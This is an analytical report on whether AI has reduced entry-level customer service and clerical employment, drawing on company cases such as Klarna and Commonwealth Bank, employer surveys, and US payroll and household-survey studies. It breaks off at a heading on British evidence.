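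These employees include many engineers and few, if any, customer service agents. The figures illustrate how a hiring freeze affects young people, but they don't measure the loss of front-office or clerical jobs. The freeze also covered far more than the work the assistant had taken over. Siemiatkowski expected AI to reduce the need for staff throughout the company, so Klarna may have turned down applicants for jobs that AI could not yet do.

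### Klarna's return to human agents

In May 2025, Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. According to Outsource Accelerator, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which resulted in "lower quality". Klarna planned to let agents work remotely and choose their hours, as Uber drivers do. It started with a pilot and hoped the new roles would eventually replace thousands of outsourced jobs.

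Klarna wanted to fill the new jobs with well-educated students, professionals and entrepreneurs who could also give feedback on its products. If it hired that way, total human employment could recover without restoring opportunities for the people who usually start in call centres, such as school-leavers.

Siemiatkowski said that AI was getting more of the customer service work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, although many headlines treated the change as proof that the automation had failed. By late 2025, he said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, Customer Experience Dive reported.

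Klarna spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier, according to the same article. The savings could still be real, because active users grew 32 percent over the year while these costs grew 19 percent, so the cost per user fell by about 10 percent. Siemiatkowski based his first claim, of $40 million in savings, on a comparison of expected spending with the budget, and a growing company can spend less than it budgeted but more than it did the year before. The drop in cost per user could also have come from cheaper contractors or other changes.

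The evidence on quality is harder to interpret. Klarna says customers are as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and that repeat enquiries fell by 25 percent. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and poor handling of complicated questions. Both accounts could be true, since the assistant mostly gets simple questions. Equal ratings on easier questions might even mean the assistant does worse than human agents would on the same questions. Alibaba's randomised trial, which avoided this problem, found lower ratings for the chats its AI agent could take.

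Customer Experience Dive also says that Klarna laid off customer service representatives, but Siemiatkowski said the company never employed any. The article may be referring to contractors' staff.

Klarna's annual report for 2025 still describes customer service as outsourced, and customers can ask to speak to a person. The company has continued to expand its use of AI. In November, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a waiting list for a personal assistant that customers can message on WhatsApp or iMessage.

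### Commonwealth Bank's 45 redundancies

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025) reports that these were among 90 job cuts announced at the time. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

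Even if that number was correct, it was small for 45 jobs. If each person spent 25 hours a week on calls, the 45 together spent 1,125 hours, and the calls that disappeared would have had to average about 34 minutes each to free up that much time. At ten minutes a call, the bot would have saved the work of about 13 people.

Staff said calls were increasing. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The bank's account could still be true, because a bot could take 2,000 calls a week while other calls grew by 3,000. But a bank planning its staffing needs to know how many calls are left for people to answer.

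The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank withdrew the redundancies in August. In a statement quoted in Human Resources Director's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank admitted that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and apologised. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the bank let the 45 employees choose whether to stay in their jobs, move to another role or leave.

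The mistake came to light because the bank tried to dismiss people who had a union. If it had instead left its next 45 call-centre vacancies unfilled, it could have made the same mistake with no redundancies to dispute and no obvious person to complain. Mistakes in hiring freezes are therefore probably much less likely to become public or be corrected than mistakes in layoffs.

Commonwealth Bank kept cutting jobs outside its call centres, including in a 2026 round covered by iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles*. The bank denied that those jobs were going overseas. The union called the redundancies "savage", according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026).

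### Deciding whether AI caused a cut

Companies can benefit from crediting AI for a smaller workforce. Investors may be happier to hear about new technology than about weak demand or earlier overhiring, and a company that sells AI can present its own job cuts as proof that the product works.

Salesforce, an American business software company, describes AI's effect on its workforce differently to different audiences. In August 2026 it told officials in Washington and California that it would cut 133 jobs, its third round of cuts that year. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*, notes that the filings don't mention AI, although chief executive Marc Benioff had spent the past year crediting AI tools for the company's efficiency. Rediff's *Salesforce To Create 'Digital Labour Platforms', Not Replace Humans* (2026) reports that three months before the filings,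 a senior official said Salesforce was using AI to support people, not replace them.

Salesforce also has a large financial interest in the answer. Its AI agent product, Agentforce, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in May 2026. In June, Salesforce (2026) agreed to buy Fin, whose AI agent answers customer service queries, for about $3.6 billion. The August layoffs are poor evidence for the efficiency gains Benioff claims, although he may be right about them. The layoffs affected about 0.2 percent of the company's staff, and many of the jobs listed in the Washington filing were in engineering.

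The size of Klarna's headcount decline depends on the starting date. HRreview's *AI halved Klarna workforce without layoffs, says chief* reports a fall from 7,400 to about 3,000, a loss of 4,400 jobs. Klarna puts the decline since late 2022 at 49 percent, which implies about 5,500 employees then. If 7,400 was an earlier peak, roughly 1,900 of the jobs had already gone by about a month after ChatGPT's release. Those would include some 800 people Klarna laid off in 2022. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that those layoffs followed a change in investor sentiment and had nothing to do with AI.

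Unions also have an interest in how people explain job cuts. Julia Angrisano, national secretary of the Finance Sector Union, accused Commonwealth Bank of "trying to dress up job cuts as innovation". She may have been right, or the bank may have overestimated what its bot could do.

Moving work abroad makes the cause of job losses harder to identify. A bank can automate its simple calls and send the rest to a cheaper country, so that both decisions reduce local jobs. National Australia Bank is cutting 2,500 staff, most of them before Christmas 2026, amid "rapid technological change", according to Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026). That phrase could cover AI, online banking or a new accounting system. In November, the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced a two-day parliamentary hearing about thousands of job cuts linked to AI and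 offshoring, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

A convincing case would need the number of customer contacts, the share that AI resolved alone, and total staff hours before and after, including contractors' hours. Klarna has published some of these figures, so its case is more informative than most. Companies have more reason to publicise a launch than a withdrawal. Klarna's reversal became widely known because its prominent chief executive gave an interview, and Commonwealth Bank's because a union went to a tribunal. A clinic that drops its phone bot and rehires a receptionist is unlikely to make the news, so nobody can estimate from press coverage how common reversals are. These companies are all in finance or software, and their experience may not apply to hotel front desks or clinics.

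### Where each kind of cut would appear

For all their faults, company accounts can reveal how an employer reduced its workforce. Payroll totals combine the different methods, which affect different people:

| What the employer does | Example | Who is affected | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lays people off | Salesforce's 133 jobs | Current staff | Departures, and sometimes a public notice |
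| Leaves vacancies unfilled | Klarna's hiring freeze | Applicants, especially young ones | Fewer hires, but no dismissals |
| Moves staff to other work | Commonwealth Bank's offer to the 45 | Current staff, and outsiders who wanted the other jobs | Little or no change in headcount |
| Buys less from contractors | Klarna's 700 agents | Contractors' staff and applicants | A change on the contractor's payroll, perhaps in another country |

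Moving staff into other roles can also reduce the number of jobs open to beginners. If a bank moves a call-centre worker into a branch vacancy, the worker keeps a job, but the bank no longer needs to recruit someone new for the branch.

Cuts at contractors matter especially in front-office work because companies outsource so much of it. A study that linked AI adoption to employment at the same company would have found no customer service jobs lost to Klarna's assistant, because the cuts were at contractors.

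### What employers report about entry-level hiring

Surveys avoid the problem of relying on a few famous companies. Three recent ones produced quite different results:

| Survey | Respondents | Result | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, late 2025 | 110 heads of human resources | 22% had at least one business leader who had stopped entry-level hiring because of AI | Research and advice for executives |
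| Open University, 2026 | 1,500 British business leaders | Nearly a fifth had stopped entry-level recruitment, and most of those blamed AI | Degrees and apprenticeships |
| Korn Ferry and AMS, published October 2026 | Employers, including heads of recruitment | 81% planned to increase early-career hiring over the next two years | Recruitment services |

The Gartner result is less dramatic than it looks because of its wording. According to Gibson (2026), in *AI automation is having an impact on entry-level hiring*, a company counts if a single business leader has stopped hiring beginners, even if every other department still hires them. The sample is also small. If Gartner had drawn it at random, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, for a range of roughly 14 to 30 percent.

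The Open University's much larger survey asked about recruitment that had already stopped. The News International's *AI is quietly wiping out entry-level jobs, experts warn* (2026) reports that 51 percent of the survey's respondents said AI had affected their hiring practices. That could mean they hired fewer beginners, changed job requirements or used software to screen applications. The article also reports that 45 percent of leaders were using AI to help junior staff finish tasks faster, and that almost a quarter believed it was creating entirely new jobs.

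Korn Ferry's result is the most optimistic and the easiest to doubt. The company owns AMS, which runs recruitment for other employers, so it benefits if clients believe entry-level hiring has a future. Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) does not give the sample size or the exact question. The report also found that 76 percent of recruitment leaders said entry-level jobs were not disappearing from their organisations, but an employer that had halved its entry-level intake could truthfully say the same.

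The three results are less contradictory than they seem. One department can stop hiring while the company expands its graduate programme, and an employer that stopped last year may plan to start again. The surveys also count employers, not jobs. Suppose that, out of 100 employers, 20 small firms stop hiring beginners and 80 larger firms increase their intake by 5 percent. If each small firm had hired five beginners a year and each larger firm 50, the total would rise by 100 even though a fifth of employers had stopped hiring. If the 20 were instead call centres that had each hired 300 a year, the total would fall by 5,800.

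This is a serious problem for judging front-office work, where high turnover means a few large employers can account for many first jobs. None of the published results separates administrative or customer service posts from other entry-level jobs. "Early-career hiring" often means recruiting graduates, so an employer could plan to hire more trainee accountants and fewer receptionists and still be among the 81 percent.

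The Korn Ferry report's closest example to clerical work is the junior recruiter. AI can already schedule their interviews, send reminders, do the first screening of applicants and answer candidates' common questions, and Korn Ferry recommends training junior recruiters earlier to advise managers and assess candidates. Gartner similarly found that most employers were using AI for the simpler tasks that beginners used to do, so beginners' skills did not match the easiest work that remained. Both firms advise employers to redesign these jobs instead of eliminating them, and both could earn money by helping them do so.

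Employers also risk nothing by reporting a plan to hire. Budgets change over two years, and the person who answers the survey may not control them. It would be better to ask the same employers each year how many receptionists, clerks and customer service staff under 25 they had hired, and compare the answers with their earlier plans. About half of Korn Ferry's respondents didn't know how their entry-level roles would change, so their predictions of how many people they will need in those roles are hard to rely on.

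## US payroll records and household surveys

Payroll records and household surveys count young workers directly, so they don't depend on what employers announce or plan. Two large American studies have used them to compare occupations with high and low AI exposure. Both found that since ChatGPT's release, young people's employment in highly exposed occupations has fallen behind their employment in less exposed ones, apparently because employers hired fewer young people. In the household survey, office and customer service jobs account for more of the decline than any other kind of work. Neither study proves that AI is the cause, and the estimates change a lot with the data, the end date and the statistical controls.

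### The payroll sample and the jobs it misses

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms with more than 26 million workers in total. The main sample follows the same firms monthly from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The paper sorts occupations into five exposure groups, using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and compares the groups at each age.

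The most exposed fifth of occupations includes customer service representatives, receptionists, general office clerks, bookkeeping clerks, tellers and medical secretaries, but also software developers, accountants and chief executives. Hotel desk clerks are in the next fifth down. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026), which updates the main results every month, shows that the most exposed fifth employed 38 percent of the sample's workers in November 2022.

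The data leave out many front-desk jobs because very few of the firms have fewer than ten employees, and shops, hotels and restaurants are underrepresented. Leisure and hospitality makes up 3.9 percent of the records, compared with 23.3 percent for manufacturing. A motel's night clerk or the receptionist at a small dental practice is therefore unlikely to appear. The results are similar when part-time and temporary workers are included, but including them does not add the missing employers.

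ADP also lacks job titles for about 30 percent of workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled many of these gaps with titles from the same worker's earlier or later records. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell 12 percent with the filled-in titles and 8 percent without them.

### The arithmetic of the 19 percent gap

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Relative to the less exposed groups, employment in the exposed ones therefore ended at

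0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

of its starting level. It was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace.

About half of this gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs. If those jobs had not grown, the gap would be 11 percent.

Some of that growth may consist of people who couldn't get office jobs. Of every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample in November 2022, about 570 were in the two most exposed groups and 430 in the others. By June 2026 there were 507 and 473. If all 43 additional workers in less exposed jobs would otherwise have worked in exposed ones, the numbers without that diversion would have been 550 and 430, and exposed occupations would have lost only about 3.5 percent of their young workers. The comparison would still show a 19 percent gap because it counts each diverted worker twice, as a loss in exposed jobs and as growth in the others. This is an extreme case, but it shows how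 the gap can overstate the number of jobs lost.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose about 6 percent, and even the most exposed group grew about 4 percent. The gap for young workers has widened, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. (News reports on earlier versions of the study gave declines of 13 or 16 percent. Those figures came from a different method, which adjusted for changes at each firm, so they aren't earlier values of the same measure.)

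### Hiring, departures and automating use

The gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have both fallen at every age and exposure level. Young workers' separation rate fell in the least exposed occupations and by a similar or larger amount in the most exposed ones, where layoffs would have raised it. The difference in hiring rates emerged after 2022.

Base pay has barely changed with automation. Among young new hires, starting pay is not obviously related to how exposed their jobs are to automation, though the data exclude overtime and bonuses. Employers seem to have hired fewer entry-level workers without lowering the pay they offer.

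Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared employment with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Occupations with one standard deviation more automating use had about 10 percent lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds, and the relationship weakened steadily with age. Complementary use was not clearly related to young workers' employment but had a small positive relationship with employment among workers over 40. In the newer usage data, customer service representatives are among the occupations with the most automating use.

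This is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, since a general slump wouldn't obviously affect young people in automated occupations most. But the occupations easiest to automate with AI may also be the easiest to automate with older software or move abroad.

### Customer service in the payroll data

The dashboard shows noticeable declines among customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30, and growth in every older group. The pattern is similar for software developers. Stock clerks, who are less exposed, show little difference by age. Among home health aides, growth was greatest for the youngest workers.

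The published results don't show how much of the 19 percent gap comes from front-office and clerical work, but two of the study's other comparisons suggest that these jobs contribute. Among occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers have a college degree, employment of young workers grew in the least exposed and shrank in the most exposed, and the divergence extended to workers aged 30. Among jobs that people can't do from home, employment of young workers also grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations, which include tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists.

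Women hold most receptionist jobs, and young women's employment has fallen faster than young men's in the occupations most exposed to AI. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, it has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year since November 2022 for women aged 22 to 25, compared with 2.5 percent for men. But young women's employment also grew more slowly than young men's in the least exposed occupations, so the lab attributes most of the AI-related difference to the occupations women work in.

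### Education, and how far the result extends

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of AI's effect, partly because the gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. The table compares the most and least exposed groups in firms that ADP has tracked since 2018. The ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors, using a method that would capture the true value in about 95 percent of samples.

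| Characteristics held constant | Difference in employment growth, ages 22–25 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| Interest rates, graduates and remote work | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Holding education constant reduces the gap from 18 points to 9. The smaller figure is more accurate if demand for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or if the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared. But if AI replaces the codified knowledge that people learn in college, holding education constant removes part of AI's effect. For clerical work, I put more weight on the comparison among occupations with few graduates, because education differs less there and a gap still appears.

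Comparisons within the same firm also give smaller estimates. Employment of young workers fell by about 7 log points in the most exposed group and 11 in the second most exposed, relative to the least exposed group. The 7-point estimate is no longer statistically significant when the sample is limited to firms with more young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the study, that these estimates became more sensitive to the choice of method after they improved their data processing.

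The gap may also be larger at ADP's clients than in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a much broader government survey, it was 2.2 points, with a range from a 5.5-point decline to a 1.1-point increase. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services (23.1 and 21.3 points). They differ most for education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed jobs did better than those in less exposed ones in the government survey.

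This matters for front-office work because many receptionists work in healthcare. Revised population estimates explain part of the disagreement, and using unweighted responses raises the survey's overall gap to 4.7 points. Even so, the ADP result is much safer to apply to a bank or an insurer than to a clinic.

### The household survey through mid-2026

Dominski and colleagues used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 60,000 households behind the official unemployment rate. It has far fewer workers than the ADP data, but it represents the whole country, including part-time staff, hotels and small firms. The researchers compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023 across about 430 occupations with young workers, using the model

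change in log employment = β × rise in exposure + controls + error.

The rise in exposure is the increase in an occupation's exposure score from pre-chatbot AI to AI agents, measured in standard deviations. One standard deviation is about 12 points on the 100-point scale, roughly the difference between the average office occupation and the average computer occupation. The headline estimate controls for the age, sex, race, education and region of each occupation's workforce at the start of the period, so it compares occupations with similar levels of education.

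For workers under 30, β is −8.2 log points, or about 8 percent fewer workers per standard deviation of exposure. The most and least exposed quarters of occupations differ by about 2.6 standard deviations, which implies a gap of about 19 percent. This happens to match the ADP figure, although the ages and exposure groups differ.

The table gives results for young workers, with standard errors in parentheses. The last column is a placebo test that repeats the analysis for changes from 2018–19 to 2021–22, before ChatGPT.

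| Workers under 30 | 2023 to 2026, log points | Placebo test, log points |
|---|---|---|
| All | −8.2 (1.9) | −0.7 (2.1) |
| Without a bachelor's degree | −9.8 (2.6) | −1.3 (2.3) |
| With a bachelor's degree | −2.9 (3.5) | −1.4 (3.1) |

The decline is clear only among young workers without a degree, the group most likely to look for a first job at a front desk. The estimate for young graduates is too imprecise to show that they did better. There was no detectable change overall among workers aged 30 to 49 or 50 to 64. But the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 in exposed occupations rose by 4.5 log points per standard deviation, so some employers may now be filling these jobs with older, better-educated people.

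Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations didn't rise. This is consistent with a decline in hiring, because people who never got a clerical job aren't counted as unemployed clerks. Dominski and colleagues also linked interviews with the same people in consecutive months. Among under-30s without a degree, the monthly number entering exposed occupations fell by 1.45 per 100 workers for each standard deviation of exposure. The number leaving also appears to have fallen, by 0.77, though that estimate isn't statistically significant. The linked data are noisy, but they too suggest that beginners are having more trouble getting into these occupations.

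Although young workers in exposed jobs saw no extra layoffs, the unemployment rate among graduates rose by about 0.55 percentage points per standard deviation, which suggests that more of them lost or left jobs in exposed occupations. A 2026 study by Hyman and colleagues, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, also found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California unemployment claims.

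### Which occupations account for the decline

Because β is a weighted average, it can be divided among occupations:

β = Σ(w × e × y) / Σ(w × e²)

Here w is the number of young workers in an occupation at the start, e is the difference between its rise in exposure and the rise the controls predict, and y is the same difference for its change in young employment. An occupation pulls the estimate down if its exposure rose more than predicted and its young employment grew less than predicted, or the reverse.

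Suppose there were only four occupations, all the same size, with these invented numbers:

| Occupation | e | y | e × y | Contribution to β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | +1 | −16 | −16 | −4.0 |
| Programming | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleaning | −1 | +6 | −6 | −1.5 |
| Nursing | −1 | +10 | −10 | −2.5 |
| Total | | | −32 | −8.0 |

Only half of the −8 estimate comes from customer service, and the rest comes from growth in cleaning and nursing, where nobody lost a job.

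In the actual data, office and administrative support accounts for 42 percent of the estimate, though it employs only 13 percent of young workers. Customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter. Computer jobs account for 2 percent, even though their exposure rose most. About two-fifths of the estimate comes from occupations whose exposure rose less than average, such as those in healthcare and food service, where employment of young workers held up or grew.

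For young workers without a degree, office work accounts for a smaller share of the estimate, 27 percent, and the comparison occupations account for about half. Registered nurses contribute as much to this estimate as customer service representatives do. If hospitals hired more young nurses because the population is ageing, the nurses' part of the estimate is unrelated to AI.

About 946,000 people under 30 worked as customer service representatives in early 2023. Three years later, that number had fallen by about 23 percent (26 log points), or roughly 220,000 people. Among under-30s without a degree, the number of secretaries and the number of bookkeeping clerks each fell by about 18 percent. These losses are large, and the raw counts don't depend on a comparison group, but the counts alone don't establish the cause.

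Office work doesn't account for all of the decline either. When Dominski and colleagues excluded it, the remaining occupations still showed a decline of 6.2 log points per standard deviation.

### How the estimate changes with the end date and with remote work

The 8 percent figure depends heavily on data from the first half of 2026. The table shows how the estimate for workers under 30 changes with the period and the controls.

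| Comparison | Log points per standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 to first half of 2026 | −8.2 | 1.9 |
| Three years ending in the last quarter of 2025 | −3.2 | 2.7 |
| Three years ending in the first quarter of 2026 | −8.2 | 2.7 |
| 2022 to 2025 | −4.4 | 1.9 |
| All quarters from 2023 to mid-2026, using AI's abilities at the time | −5.1 | 2.1 |
| Headline period, same change in remote work | −7.6 | 2.0 |
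| Headline period, same initial level of remote work | −5.7 | 2.7 |
| Headline period, same level and change | −4.7 | 2.8 |
| Headline period, same mix of industries | −6.6 | 2.2 |

The estimate more than doubled in one quarter, just as AI agents were coming into wide use at work. Agents may have contributed, but three months is little time for an employer to cut its young workforce that much. Both quarterly estimates have large standard errors, so sampling noise could explain much of the jump. The estimate of a 3 to 5 percent effect by 2025 rests on more data than the 8 percent estimate.

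Remote work could also reduce hiring of beginners, because they are harder to train at a distance. Controlling for the level of remote work lowers the estimate by about a third, and other versions of this control lower it by up to nearly half. Some of those smaller estimates are no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

### Other American evidence on hiring

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses official employment records from the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Tucker found fewer young people entering exposed industries and broadly the same pattern by age as in the ADP data. Because these are government records, the result doesn't depend on which firms buy ADP's services. But Tucker could compare only industries, not occupations. An insurer's claims clerks and actuaries are counted in the same industry, so the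 study can't show how much of the decline is in clerical jobs.

Anthropic's March 2026 report, which introduced observed exposure, used data from the Current Population Survey. It found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 14 percent compared with 2022. The decline was barely statistically significant, and there was no decline among older workers. The result pools exposed occupations, so it doesn't isolate customer service or data entry.

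Economists at the Federal Reserve's regional banks have emphasised different causes. Tyler Atkinson and Shane Yamco of the Dallas Fed reported in January 2026 that young workers' employment had dropped in highly exposed occupations. Dominski and colleagues cite this analysis as further evidence that fewer young people are entering these jobs. William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, writing for the St. Louis Fed, instead emphasise the business cycle. They describe a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market in which employers keep their staff and young people suffer because they depend most on new openings.

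### Could a general hiring slowdown explain the gap?

A slowdown that reduced hiring equally everywhere would shrink the youngest age group fastest, as at Klarna. It would not, by itself, create a gap between exposed and less exposed occupations, but young people enter these occupations at different ages. Many warehouse workers start at 18, so by 22 they already have jobs and benefit when employers avoid layoffs. Future accountants look for their first jobs after college, at 22 or later. A hiring freeze could therefore hit young people in exposed occupations such as accounting harder, even if AI played no part.

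Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by looking at workers aged 18 to 21 and occupations that don't require a degree, where people start at more similar ages. They found a similar gap in both, though the data for the younger group are more volatile. The objection is therefore weaker for receptionists and clerks than for accountants. A slowdown could still matter if employers froze office hiring more than other hiring, for example because they had overhired during the pandemic.

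### Interest rates and the technology slump

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates discourage hiring, but they tend to most affect jobs such as construction, which have low AI exposure. Controlling for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the ADP estimate at 18 points, and Tucker also found only a limited role for interest rates. The gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. The sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

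The slump in technology hiring explains even less. Removing computer occupations changes the ADP estimate by less than half a point and makes the household survey estimate slightly larger. Removing technology companies from the ADP sample lowers the estimate from 19 points to 17. (This version uses firms tracked since 2021, so it starts from 19 instead of 18.)

### Declines that began before ChatGPT

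Timing is a more serious problem. Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that the market for exposed jobs had started to weaken in early 2022, so ChatGPT, which was released that November, can't have caused the initial decline.

The ADP data show the same early weakening. Young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, since many could work from home while restaurants and shops closed. Their position relative to the least exposed group rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic gain by about November 2022, and the other 17 took these workers below their relative position before the pandemic.

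The decline continued for more than three years after late 2022, when a simple return to normal should have ended. This is good evidence against the claim that the whole decline is a pandemic effect, but it doesn't show that AI became the cause then. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that, with the broadest set of controls, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably caused the earlier ones. A later start for AI's effect is also more plausible given how slowly most companies adopt new software.

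The flat result of the household survey's placebo test also helps, but the test combines all occupations. Because clerical jobs were already declining before generative AI, young clerks and customer service representatives need a separate test, which is missing.

### What the null results can rule out

Several of these findings are null results: estimates statistically indistinguishable from zero. A null result is strong evidence against an effect only if the study would probably have detected that effect. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate.

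Dominski and colleagues estimate that total employment changed by −1.9 log points per standard deviation of exposure, with a standard error of 1.45, so they could reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more. Workers under 30 make up about a quarter of employment, so an 8 percent decline among them would reduce the total by only about 2 percent, which a study this precise would detect less than a third of the time. The null result makes very large job losses in exposed occupations unlikely, but it is compatible with serious losses among entry-level workers.

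The estimated change in unemployment for all workers under 30 is a fall of 0.04 percentage points, with a 95 percent range from −0.6 to +0.55. That range only just excludes a scenario in which employers laid off 8 percent of young workers, evenly over three years, and each person was then unemployed for three months. In that scenario, about 0.7 percent of the group would be unemployed because of the layoffs at any one time (8 × 3/36). If people found new jobs within two months, the range wouldn't exclude it.

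The evidence against layoffs is stronger for young workers without a degree. The same calculation predicts a rise of about 0.8 points for them, but the top of the estimated range is about 0.2. The ADP records, which measure departures directly, also show no increase.

The ADP result is no longer clear once all controls are included, but this doesn't show that the effect is zero. The estimate is an 8-point decline, with a range from a 19-point decline to a 3-point increase, so the data are consistent with both no gap and one as large as the original estimate. The American Community Survey's null result is more informative because its range excludes a national gap close to the 13 points in the ADP sample in 2024.

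The placebo test also gave a null result, with a range of −4.7 to +3.3 log points. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations could therefore already have been falling by 3 or 4 percent every three years before ChatGPT. A trend of that size could explain most of the decline measured up to 2025, but only about half of the 8 percent decline measured up to mid-2026.

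## Hiring records, job advertisements and the remote-work explanation

Payroll records and household surveys mainly count who has a job. Online career profiles and job advertisements give a closer view of hiring, and studies that use them also find that employers hired fewer juniors after 2022. But people can do many AI-exposed jobs from home, and one large study finds that most of AI's apparent effect disappears once it accounts for remote work. Comparing customer service, which people often do from home, with reception, which they can't, would help separate the two explanations. None of the studies below does this directly, but the nearest evidence suggests that remote work doesn't explain the whole decline in clerical hiring.

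### What career profiles and advertisements record

Most career-profile data come from LinkedIn, where people list their own jobs. The data company Revelio Labs extracts the employer, job title and dates from each entry, so a new entry counts as a hire and an end date as a separation. It also assigns each job one of seven seniority levels, estimated from the title, the employer, and the person's work history and age. Researchers usually call the bottom two levels junior.

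These records cover clerical workers unevenly. A financial analyst has good reason to keep a profile up to date, while a hotel desk clerk may not have one. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares Revelio's records with official statistics and finds that they overrepresent managers and professionals. This skew barely changed between 2021 and 2025, so it shouldn't create a false trend, but the records still provide little evidence about receptionists because they include so few. People also add new jobs to their profiles late, which can make recent hiring look weaker than it was.

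Seniority levels are a rough guide to experience. A receptionist with twenty years' experience may still count as junior because of her title. If an employer starts hiring people like her instead of school-leavers, the junior share of its hires may not change.

Job advertisements show what employers wanted but don't record whom they hired. Some never lead to a hire, while a call centre may recruit fifty people with one advertisement. Over half of American advertisements and about 80 percent of Australian ones state no experience requirement, often because the job has none. Researchers can give extra weight to similar advertisements that do state one, but this will understate openings for beginners if the advertisements that don't are mostly for beginners.

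Lightcast, the main supplier of this data, labels an advertisement junior or senior only if the wording is clear and calls the rest intermediate. An advertisement for a "receptionist" could therefore count as intermediate even if it is open to someone who has never worked.

### Firms that recruit AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger tried to identify firms that were adopting AI, instead of relying on exposure scores. They searched 199 million American job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model" and found them in 603,152. They then used a language model to pick out the 131,845 that sought someone to build generative AI into a firm's work. They counted any firm with at least one such advertisement as an adopter, which gave 10,433 adopters out of 281,111 firms. The adopters accounted for 16 percent of employment in the data.

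Junior employment at adopting firms kept pace with other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment kept growing. The decline came from a drop in junior hiring, which was much larger than the drop in departures. Slightly more juniors at adopting firms were promoted.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, which removes anything that affected the whole firm equally. They again found a gap of about 9 percent. Among juniors at adopting firms, employment in highly exposed occupations fell by roughly 7 log points relative to the least exposed ones.

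However, the decline began in early 2023, before most of these firms had advertised for an AI specialist. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over. Another possibility is that the adopters differed from other firms in ways that affected their hiring after 2022. They had five times as many employees on average, and about half were in professional services or information.

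A further analysis lines firms up by the date of their first such advertisement. There is no significant difference in the two years before that date. Junior employment starts to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and is down 8 percent after two years. This is better evidence for the AI explanation, although an advertisement is only a rough guide to when a firm started using AI.

The result is hard to apply to front-office work. The main estimates pool all junior jobs, and the high-exposure group combines clerical jobs with programming and other professional work. The method also misses employers that buy ready-made AI tools. A clinic that subscribes to an AI phone service and never recruits a specialist counts as a non-adopter, even if it has stopped hiring receptionists.

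### Evidence from Britain

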